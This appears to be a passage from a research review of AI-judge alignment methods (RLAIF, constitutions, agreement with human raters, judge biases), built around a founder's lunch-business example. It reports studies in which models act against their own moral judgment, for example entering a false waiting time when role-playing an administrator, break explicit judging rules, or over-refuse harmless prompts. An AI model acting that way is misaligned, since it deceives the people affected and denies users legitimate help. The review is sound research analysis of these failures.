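If larger models encode human values better, the ceiling on how well their judgments can reflect those values rises with size. Young cites Lee and colleagues' finding that larger judges do better, but larger models are better at most things, so this is weak evidence that they encode values better. A model may have no representation of novel dilemmas, the norms of particular cultures or changes in values after its training data ends, and Young thinks human feedback remains necessary for these. Prompting sets a second ceiling, because a model could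 encode a value perfectly and still not apply it under any constitution anyone can write.

### Do models encode values this way?

Young's paper contains no new experiments, but other work from 2026 bears on its assumptions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in seven models that had only been pretrained. A linear measure separated all five in every model, though only by a lenient standard. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text settled during pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40°, without rebuilding them.

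These findings support the claim that moral content comes from pretraining. But Young also relies on earlier work showing that one direction controls whether a model refuses a request, and that this direction exists before safety training. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, the final refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its precursor in the pretrained model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Post-training seems to have built most of the final direction, so refusal is poor evidence that training merely draws out what was already there.

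A single $v^*$ is harder to defend. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a separate direction for each of six moral concerns in smaller OLMo models. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, or about 75°. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tests whether one shared axis can predict which of two conflicting values a response will favour, for pairs whose labels were held back. Average scores for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The axis worked best when one value was helpfulness or autonomy and worse when both were protective, as with honesty and privacy, so it may mostly capture the contrast between giving users what they want and protecting someone.

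Young's appendix allows for several value directions. If two of them are separated by an angle $\theta$ in a plane, the directions that improve both span $180° - \theta$. If the founder's values and an investor's were 120° apart, only a 60° range would serve both, and any other direction would serve at most one of them. Young accepts that this makes writing a constitution a normative choice.

The appendix also drops the assumption that value is linear. For small $\lambda$, training still helps if the judge's score and the true value rise together across the policy's responses. But some qualities have a best amount, and Young concedes that no single condition in the theory covers them. A review can be too gentle or too harsh, so a constitution that demands candour improves a timid assistant but makes an already harsh one worse. Constitutional AI's overtrained models, which became too harsh,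 fit this pattern.

### A value or a proxy for it

Young admits that nothing guarantees a constitution elicits true values "rather than a proxy satisfying the prompt". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show how easily elicitation methods can find a proxy instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, without post-training, political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method they tried sorted them mainly by political leaning. In another test, they modified maths problems by adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. The model represented the right answer well enough for the methods to find it on the unmodified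 problems, but another feature was more prominent.

The wording of a value is also a poor guide to how training on it will change a model's choices on other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They measured how each copy's choices changed on the other values. On Young's account, two values should move together when the model's internal directions for them are close. The angles between these directions did predict the changes, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible 0.89, while similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05.

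*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a direction that could steer a model although it contributed little to the model's ordinary computation at the places tested. Changing a model's behaviour by pushing it along a direction, as researchers often do, is therefore weaker evidence that the direction matters than it seems.

### Is judging simply easier than writing?

A simpler solution to the puzzle is that a model may recognise good answers that it rarely produces, since checking a proof is quick while finding one can take a long search. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for training that exploits this, because it concentrates the model's probability on answers that the model itself scores highly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, explain RLAIF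 in the same way. Young regards the two accounts as complementary, with sharpening for tasks that have a checkable answer and latent values for those that don't. Both apply to the founder's review, because noticing the missing $6 is arithmetic, while telling her about it when she hopes for praise is a matter of values.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on plain statements of 150 invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and after further training on unrelated facts, they could still recognise correct answers for longer than they could produce them. When the researchers replaced a fact, the models wrote the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as true. The study didn't test values, but if values behave similarly, a model used as a judge might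 keep approving of a norm after its developers had replaced it.

However, judging answers isn't always easier to learn than producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better solutions did not make it better at checking them, though training it to check solutions did improve the ones it produced.

The gap between judging and acting also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models scenarios in which someone could gain by breaking a rule. In one, a hospital administrator could protect her job by reporting a false waiting time. When asked about her, OLMo-3 judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but when cast in her role, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted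 against its own judgment in about one in five. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 also showed a gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable gap, so dilution in pretraining can't explain the difference. Thinking time probably accounts for part of the gap, because the models reasoned before they judged but answered with a single letter when they acted. The gap shrank when they reasoned before acting.

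If a model's judgments are wrong, aligning its behaviour with them makes things worse. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can also pass a consistency test with useless answers, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would combine consistency training with outside rewards for being helpful and specific.

### Moral judgments without human labels

The most direct test of latent values is to see what a pretrained model produces without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) does this with Internal Coherence Maximization, a method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with random true-or-false labels on a few claims, then repeatedly proposes labeling another claim or changing an existing label. A set of labels scores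 well if the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The method keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so the search doesn't get stuck.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the method on four pretrained models. On 2,024 everyday claims from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, each model's labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B had done barely better than chance. Three of the four models did slightly better after training on their own labels than after training on human ones.

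The tests also included 4,096 items from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral frameworks. Mistral 7B's score rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. On 8,094 statements about the rights of different social groups, the average error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for their chatbot versions when simply asked. A reward model trained without human labels reached 71% to 75% accuracy on Norm Bank, close to the accuracy of one trained with them.

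These are large gains, and they show that a pretrained model can supply moral labels that its ordinary answers don't reveal. But the labels it matched reflect common opinion. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought, not as an endorsed standard. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which raters largely agreed. Both benchmarks were public before these models appeared, so some of the answers may have been in the training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that models represent people's aggregate responses to classic dilemmas, with a narrow Western and English-speaking slant, and that they tend to be more rigid than people.

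$v^*$ might instead stand for considered judgment. Nothing in Young's mathematics rules this out, and pretraining text includes court rulings, moral philosophy and people's accounts of what they came to regret. But the hypothesis covers only judgments the model already encodes, while the idealized overseer was supposed to reach new ones by thinking. When Reblitz-Richardson examined moral dilemmas in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the representations seemed to encode the conflict between two concerns without a settled verdict. A judge that reasons in writing might resolve the conflict. In *Principled Under Pressure*, however, reasoning moved OLMo-3 toward a written approval rule even when following it would harm someone who wasn't present.

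A better test would use questions that people answer differently after several hours of thought, and check whether the elicited labels match their first or later answers. The founder's choice between her two reviews is such a case. Norm Bank and ETHICS can't support this test because they don't record how people's answers change with thought.

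## How well do AI judges match human judgment, and is that the right test?

Developers usually check an AI judge against ordinary human ratings, which people give without thinking for long. They can train one model on AI feedback and another on human feedback, then ask people which model's responses they prefer. They can also count how often the judge and a person choose the same response. AI judges do well on both tests in many tasks, but a good result can mean several things.

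### Training on AI feedback and on human feedback

Constitutional AI left open whether human labels would have worked as well as the judge's. Lee and colleagues compared the two in 2023 using Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. They started with a very small PaLM 2 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, then trained one copy with RLHF and another with RLAIF, in which a much larger PaLM 2 model was the judge.

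For summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the supervised baseline 71% of the time and preferred the RLHF model to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two models directly split almost evenly. On a third task, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

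The size of the judge mattered little. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time with the larger judge and 68% of the time with a judge no larger than the policy. Combining human and AI feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

These results show that AI labels could replace human labels without making the responses less appealing to human readers. But the evaluators ranked responses much as the original human raters had, so the win rates don't measure whether either model would satisfy someone who had spent an afternoon studying its responses.

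### Where judges and people agree

Counting how often AI and human judges agree is easier, because it doesn't require training a policy. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether responses broke a stated rule. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students to choose between answers to 300 Chinese-language questions from university subjects. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judged which of two systems would satisfy a user more. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports.

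| Task | Two people agree | A person and an AI judge agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding broken rules | 88.9% | 86.7% | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Choosing the better answer | 77–80% | 74–90% | Jin and colleagues |
| Predicting user satisfaction, without ties | 65.1% | 76.3% | *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* |
| Choosing the better research report | 58% | 68% | *The Alien Space of Science* |

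People agree with each other most when they have something definite to check, and on those tasks AI judges agree with people almost as often. On the last two tasks, where people often disagree, a judge agrees with a person more often than another person does. Persuasion shows a similar pattern. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority verdict 72% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's.

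Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models and three trained annotators score 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80, and half of the models agreed with them about that well or better. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models graded answers to professional questions against detailed rubrics. Two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other, and two of the three AI judges had a kappa of 0.60 with the experts.

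AI judges do much worse on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) contains 1,800 pairs of texts matched for correctness and length, so that only qualities such as style and originality separate them. On average, fourteen AI judges chose the same text as trained annotators 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for human-written stories with people's scores on 11 qualities. The rank correlation was above 0.30 for only one quality, and it was 0.01 for surprise.

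Newer models have not closed this gap. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on documents that averaged more than 9,000 tokens. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 53% of creative-writing pairs and on 41% of pairs of medical reviews compared for insight. Judging was far easier with a reference answer. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received one, its accuracy at deciding whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer rose from 60% to 89%.

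Low agreement may be due to erratic human labels rather than a faulty judge. *Beyond Correctness* required two of three annotators to prefer the same text, which they always will unless someone calls a tie, but it also required a clear gap in scores. One small reward model that reasons in writing before it scores picked the human-preferred text in 81.8% of the English pairs, so the labels must follow a pattern that a model can detect but most judges missed.

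### What people disagree about

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 AI judges which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. Pairs of judges agreed on 88.2% of the single-quality comparisons but only 74.0% of the overall winners. Among seven people who rated 23 cases, the figures were 92.3% and 62.1%. The researchers had picked nearly all of those cases because AI judges disagreed about them, so the human figures don't describe typical pairs of responses.

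Two raters could likewise agree that the blunt review of the lunch business is more accurate and the kind one more encouraging, yet choose differently because they weigh accuracy and encouragement differently. An agreement rate counts this disagreement the same as one caused by inattention. If the founder's priorities differ from the typical rater's, a judge can agree with the raters and still fail to reflect hers.

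Differences in priorities don't fully explain why AI judges disagree. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, even though that question has a right answer, at least in principle.

### Do the labels record preferences at all?

The standard assumption behind preference models, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is that each label is a noisy measure of how much a response is really worth to people. Two papers from 2026 question whether raters have a settled preference to measure.

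Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, borrowed an experiment from psychology. Fifty online participants read pairs of AI responses, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", though it described Lucifer as a planet.

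The page didn't show the two responses side by side, and some participants who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fit their original choice. So missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, but it does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a considered preference.

Wu also told fifteen AI judges, without any pressure, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The judges had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the judges had originally given only a verdict, with no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught almost every false claim.

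In a third experiment, Wu trained small reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy at picking preferred responses by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved once 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. Reversing the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and preferences seem most likely to be unstable for close pairs. A developer who watched only accuracy could miss most of this damage.

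Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. One rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and that of a similar request in different words at 0. 16.7% of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts that the researchers judged equivalent.

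The paper distinguishes *non-attitudes*, where people have no opinion but answer anyway, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content ratings at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general.

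Annotators' inconsistency can still change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as a bias toward leniency among inconsistent annotators. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

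Unstable ratings are less of a problem for the idealized overseer, whose considered judgment need not exist before reflection. The founder may have no view of the two reviews until she has worked through the costs. But if her conclusion depends on the order in which she learns the facts, equally careful thought could lead her to different verdicts, and an AI judge would have no single verdict to match.

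### Extension, evidence and authority

How much disagreement matters also depends on why developers consult people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. OpenAI described the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, this way and selected them partly for their agreement with the researchers. In *evidence*, annotators help the designers learn facts or find out what a community believes. In *authority*, annotators have a right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, as a jury or legislature might.

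Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are used for extension or as evidence about facts, because the annotators are then aiming at one standard. The check makes little sense for the other uses. If annotators represent a population with differing values, their disagreement is part of what the designers want to learn, and removing the dissenters would misrepresent the population's views.

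An AI judge is best suited to extending its designers' judgment to more cases. The designers write principles, the judge applies them to millions of responses, and the designers can test it against their own labels. In an approval-directed system, the overseer takes the designers' place, so the judge would need to be tested against the overseer's labels rather than those of a pool of contractors.

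An AI judge can also supply evidence. It can detect that the founder loses a dollar on every lunch, and Coyne suggests that when it applies a principle, it draws on what its training text shows about what the words mean. But several AI judges provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. In the study by Jin and colleagues, most pairs of AI judges agreed on more than 90% of comparisons, well above the rate for any two people. If AI judges make the same mistakes, adding more of them won't cancel those mistakes out.

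Authority is the hardest role for an AI judge to fill. According to Coyne, annotators have authority only if they are a representative sample of the public and the designers consent to be bound by them. A language model isn't a member of the public, however well it predicts what the public would say. It can apply principles chosen by a representative group, as in Collective Constitutional AI, but any authority then belongs to the group.

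### How a better judge can agree less

Suppose that hurried raters match considered judgment on 75% of pairs and an AI judge matches it on 85%, and that their errors are independent. With two responses to choose from, a rater and the judge agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $a$ is the rater's accuracy and $j$ is the judge's, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = aj + (1-a)(1-j) = 0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.675$$

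The judge agrees with a rater on 67.5% of pairs. A second judge that copied all of the rater's verdicts would agree on 100%, so a developer who selected judges by agreement would choose it, even though it would match considered judgment on only 75% of pairs.

By the same formula, two raters agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is less often than either agrees with the better judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical ceiling for an AI judge on subjective tasks, but a judge that makes fewer errors than people can exceed it. The results for user satisfaction and research reports in the table above fit this explanation.

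They fit a less flattering explanation too. Hurried raters may share a first impression, such as a liking for the warmer review, and the judge may simply track that impression more steadily than any one rater does. Suppose raters match the shared first impression on 75% of pairs and the judge matches it on 85%, while the impression itself matches considered judgment on only 70%. If the errors are again independent, the agreement rates stay exactly the same:

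| | Raters share considered judgment | Raters share a first impression |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The judge agrees with a rater | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| A rater matches considered judgment | 75% | 60% |
| The judge matches considered judgment | 85% | 64% |

More quick ratings, however many, would not distinguish the two columns. Han and colleagues face a similar problem with four models that agreed unusually well with annotators. They say this could reflect either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments.

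Agreement between AI judges and human raters can be evidence that AI feedback matches the overseer's judgment when the raters share the overseer's values or check against a standard the overseer accepts, such as reference answers or explicit rules. It is much weaker evidence of what the overseer would approve after reflection, because AI judges and raters can also agree by sharing a first impression.

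### Labels that would test reflection

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's first and later answers would test how well it matches their judgment after reflection, provided that they had the relevant facts and good help the second time. If the raters in the example changed their verdicts on 250 of 1,000 pairs, the copy would match their later verdict on none of those 250, while the better judge would match it on about 212.

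People also change their answers for no reason, as the repeated ratings of one greeting show. A comparison group should therefore rate the pairs again after the same delay but without the extra time and help. Wu recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which would also make it easier to see what had changed.

Raters should be able to say that both responses are defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast the single option people pick under a forced choice with all the options they would consistently endorse when rating carefully. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen using ordinary agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

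Expert labels are a partial substitute for long deliberation, since experts have done some of the thinking in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, graded AI-written answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The model was given the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its scores for language and style were close to the examining committee's, so a test of style alone would have made it look like a competent examiner. But it overlooked many of the legal and logical faults the committee found, and gave 85 points to an answer much weaker than one it gave 90.

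However, expertise doesn't settle questions of value. An accountant's label could show whether a judge had noticed the missing courier, but only the founder can say whether she would still rather risk her savings on the business once she knew about the loss.

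## Does the judge follow the written principles or its own learned preferences?

Only the founder can say how much risk she wants to take with her savings, but nobody asks her during training. An AI judge has to choose between the two reviews of her lunch business using written principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and these may not be enough to decide. The kind review could cost her those savings, while the blunt one could upset her and end a plan she has worked on for a year. The principle doesn't include a way to compare financial loss with disappointment, so the judge has to decide how to compare them itself.

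### How an unstated weighting decides the label

Suppose a constitution contains two principles, one favouring honesty about problems and one favouring support for the user. A judge scores both reviews on each:

| Principle | Blunt review | Kind review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about problems | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Support for the user | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

If honesty gets weight $w$ and support gets $1-w$, the blunt review leads by

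$$0.7w - 0.6(1-w) = 1.3w - 0.6$$

A judge that gives honesty a weight of 0.6 prefers the blunt review by 0.18, while one that gives it a weight of 0.3 prefers the kind review by 0.21. The judges produce opposite labels even though they assign the same four scores, and the preference model is trained only on the labels.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent value completion* for a verdict that depends on an undeclared trade-off. By the paper's standard, principles support a winner only if the same response leads under every weighting they permit. Here the blunt review's lead can be anything from −0.6 to 0.7, so neither review wins. If the developers added that honesty must count for at least half, the blunt review's lead would be at least 0.05, and it would win.

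Courts face a similar problem when they apply general rules to particular cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges and draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a court must balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. The court then gives its reasons, which inform later decisions, whereas a bare comparison label comes with none. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) adds that precedent develops slowly enough for people to review and correct it, while a deployed model can repeat a questionable interpretation across millions of conversations at once.

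Like courts, AI judges have to decide whether to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested AI judges without guidance and with instructions to read rules either narrowly or broadly. Their default reading depended on both the model and the rule, and for many rules the models reached different judgments. The instructions reduced this disagreement, so developers can limit a judge's discretion by specifying how it should read the rules.

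### How often the principles leave room

Buyl and colleagues measured how often a set of principles settles a comparison. They applied 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI to two public datasets of human safety comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, fitted each principle better. The principles were in *consensus* if at least one favoured a response and none favoured the other, in *conflict* if two favoured different responses, and *indifferent* if none favoured either. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. A judge has even more freedom when the principles are indifferent, because they give no reason to choose either response.

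Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's. DeepSeek-V3 did so 15.6% and 7.7% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3% and 6.9%. The models followed the principles more closely than people did. However, the comparison favours the models, because the researchers chose the principles after the raters had finished, and another model determined what each principle implied.

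The models resembled the raters less when principles conflicted. In Anthropic's data, the raters most often sided with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly prioritized democracy, human rights and non-Western views. The models ranked between 35% and 53% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the raters, where a random ranking would reverse 50%. On the Peking University data, they reversed only 16% to 25% of pairs, so the mismatch depends heavily on whose ratings are used.

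### What changes when the principles change

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested how short a constitution could be by training models using a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power, though more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. One sentence can't spell out what is best for humanity, so the models must have supplied most of the standard themselves. The developers liked that standard, but the principle alone didn't guarantee that they would.

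Pan and colleagues tested whether a judge can refrain from picking a winner when its instructions don't say how to weigh one criterion against another. They gave six open models a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models were told to choose a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response had an advantage, they had to call the comparison undetermined, and the instructions explicitly banned majority voting among the criteria. All six models handled every clear case correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting cases, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model picked the same response again after the researchers swapped the order. Every one of those choices matched the banned majority vote, going to the response that was better on more criteria.

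Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, never broke it in 400 judgments of conflicts in actual responses. But better reasoning can't recover a rule that nobody wrote. When the researchers left the trade-offs unspecified, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had relied on.

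An explicit rule can also fail because the judge scores the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs on which four human raters all saw the same conflict among helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, because its own scores showed no conflict. People also score the criteria differently from one another. In the same dataset, the rule contradicted raters' overall choices in only 0.6% of comparisons when applied to their own scores, but in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of three other raters. A judge meant to speak for the founder therefore needs her view of what counts as honest or supportive, as well as her weighting of the criteria.

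In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) kept the principles fixed and changed how they were applied. They had language models derive principles from existing preference data, then compared the choices of an AI judge that read the whole list with a simple count of how many principles favoured each response. The two methods agreed on only 73% of new comparisons, rising to 78% after the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones. When applying individual principles, two different models favoured the same response about 73% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from inconsistency between runs, and the remaining eight points or so reflect different readings of the same words.

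In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (October 2026), Lyu and Rahmani had Llama-3.3-70B record ten attributes of each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and whether the response was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these attributes into verdicts such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts produced the preference label. The same model then read the eight rules in plain words and judged directly. Its direct judgments reversed the labels on 93 of 443 pairs, or 21%.

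Lyu and Rahmani treat neither set of labels as the truth. The direct judge didn't receive the detailed definitions of the attributes, which may explain some reversals, and the rule-based method had selected all the pairs. Still, the choice of labels affected the trained model. Gemma-4-12B refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones after training on the direct judge's labels, compared with 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels. Its refusals of toxic prompts did not detectably differ.

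Even the numbering of a rubric can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels without changing the descriptions. If judges responded only to the descriptions, their scores should have matched the originals once converted back, apart from the usual variation between runs. The reversal affected every judge to some degree.

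*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varied the rubric while holding the judge fixed, and found that the rubric mattered more than the judge. This is compatible with the other results, because a checklist of specific items leaves the judge less to weigh than a general principle about harm. However, when models revised the rubrics, the text drifted toward the reviser's own standard, and this held for three revisers on three datasets. A model's preferences can therefore enter the standard before any judge applies it, which is a concern when models help to draft constitutions, as Claude models did for Anthropic.

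### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Some of a judge's leanings come from pretraining, before developers apply any constitution or preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading preference models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had found earlier that a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

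The new study found that, across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships. The effect was of medium size, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences.

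They then trained preference models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

One-word answers are a narrow test and don't show that a Llama-based judge would choose a different review for the founder, but they complicate Young's latent value hypothesis. If a constitution brings out values learned in pretraining, models with different pretraining can balance those values differently. That could matter to a founder who has to weigh running her own company against giving her brother a job. More comparisons may not fix the problem in RLAIF either, because the judge that produces them has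 its own inherited leanings.

### Position, length and confident tone

Judges can also respond to features that have little to do with values. A preference for longer answers was a major problem in early AI judges, but it has shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers in 541,000 judgments. All 21 scored below 0.011 on its measure of length bias, whereas studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length.

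Position bias persists, and repeated runs can hide it. Norman and colleagues found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had a severe position bias, since a judge that always favours the first response gives the same verdict every time if the order stays the same. Pan and colleagues found that this bias can matter a lot when a rule names no winner. GLM-4-9B, one of the six models they tested, was right in every clear case, whichever response came first. But in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts (57%), it chose the same position after the order was swapped, and so picked opposite responses. Three of the other five models never did this. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did, turns such a verdict into a tie.

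Confident tone is harder to separate from quality. A judge should prefer "You lose a dollar on every lunch" to "delivery may affect your margins" because it is more informative, but it is also more confident. A fair test would keep the facts fixed and vary only how certain the wording sounds, including versions where the certainty isn't justified. A bias toward confidence can also come from the written principles, as with Kimi K2's rules against hedging.

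### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Human raters use discretion too, but developers can't rerun a rater under slightly different instructions with no memory of the first attempt. With an AI judge they can, and they also have more to inspect. Lyu and Rahmani could reproduce all 465 labels in their main dataset from stored records, without running the language model again. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a recorded attribute, a rule or the ranking. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identifies directions inside the model linked to position and length bias and uses them to switch those biases off, but warns that someone could also use them to strengthen the biases.

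An inspected label can still be wrong. When Llama judged whether prompts asked for step-by-step instructions, it matched the most common human answer in only 76% of cases. In all 43 errors, it labeled a prompt as asking for instructions when people had not. A single AI judge can repeat such a mistake throughout the dataset, whereas a person would affect only the prompts assigned to them.

The difference is clearest if we average $n$ ratings of the same response. Let $b$ be an error that all the ratings share, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of their independent errors. The expected squared error of the average is

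$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Calling one judge thousands of times shrinks only the second term.

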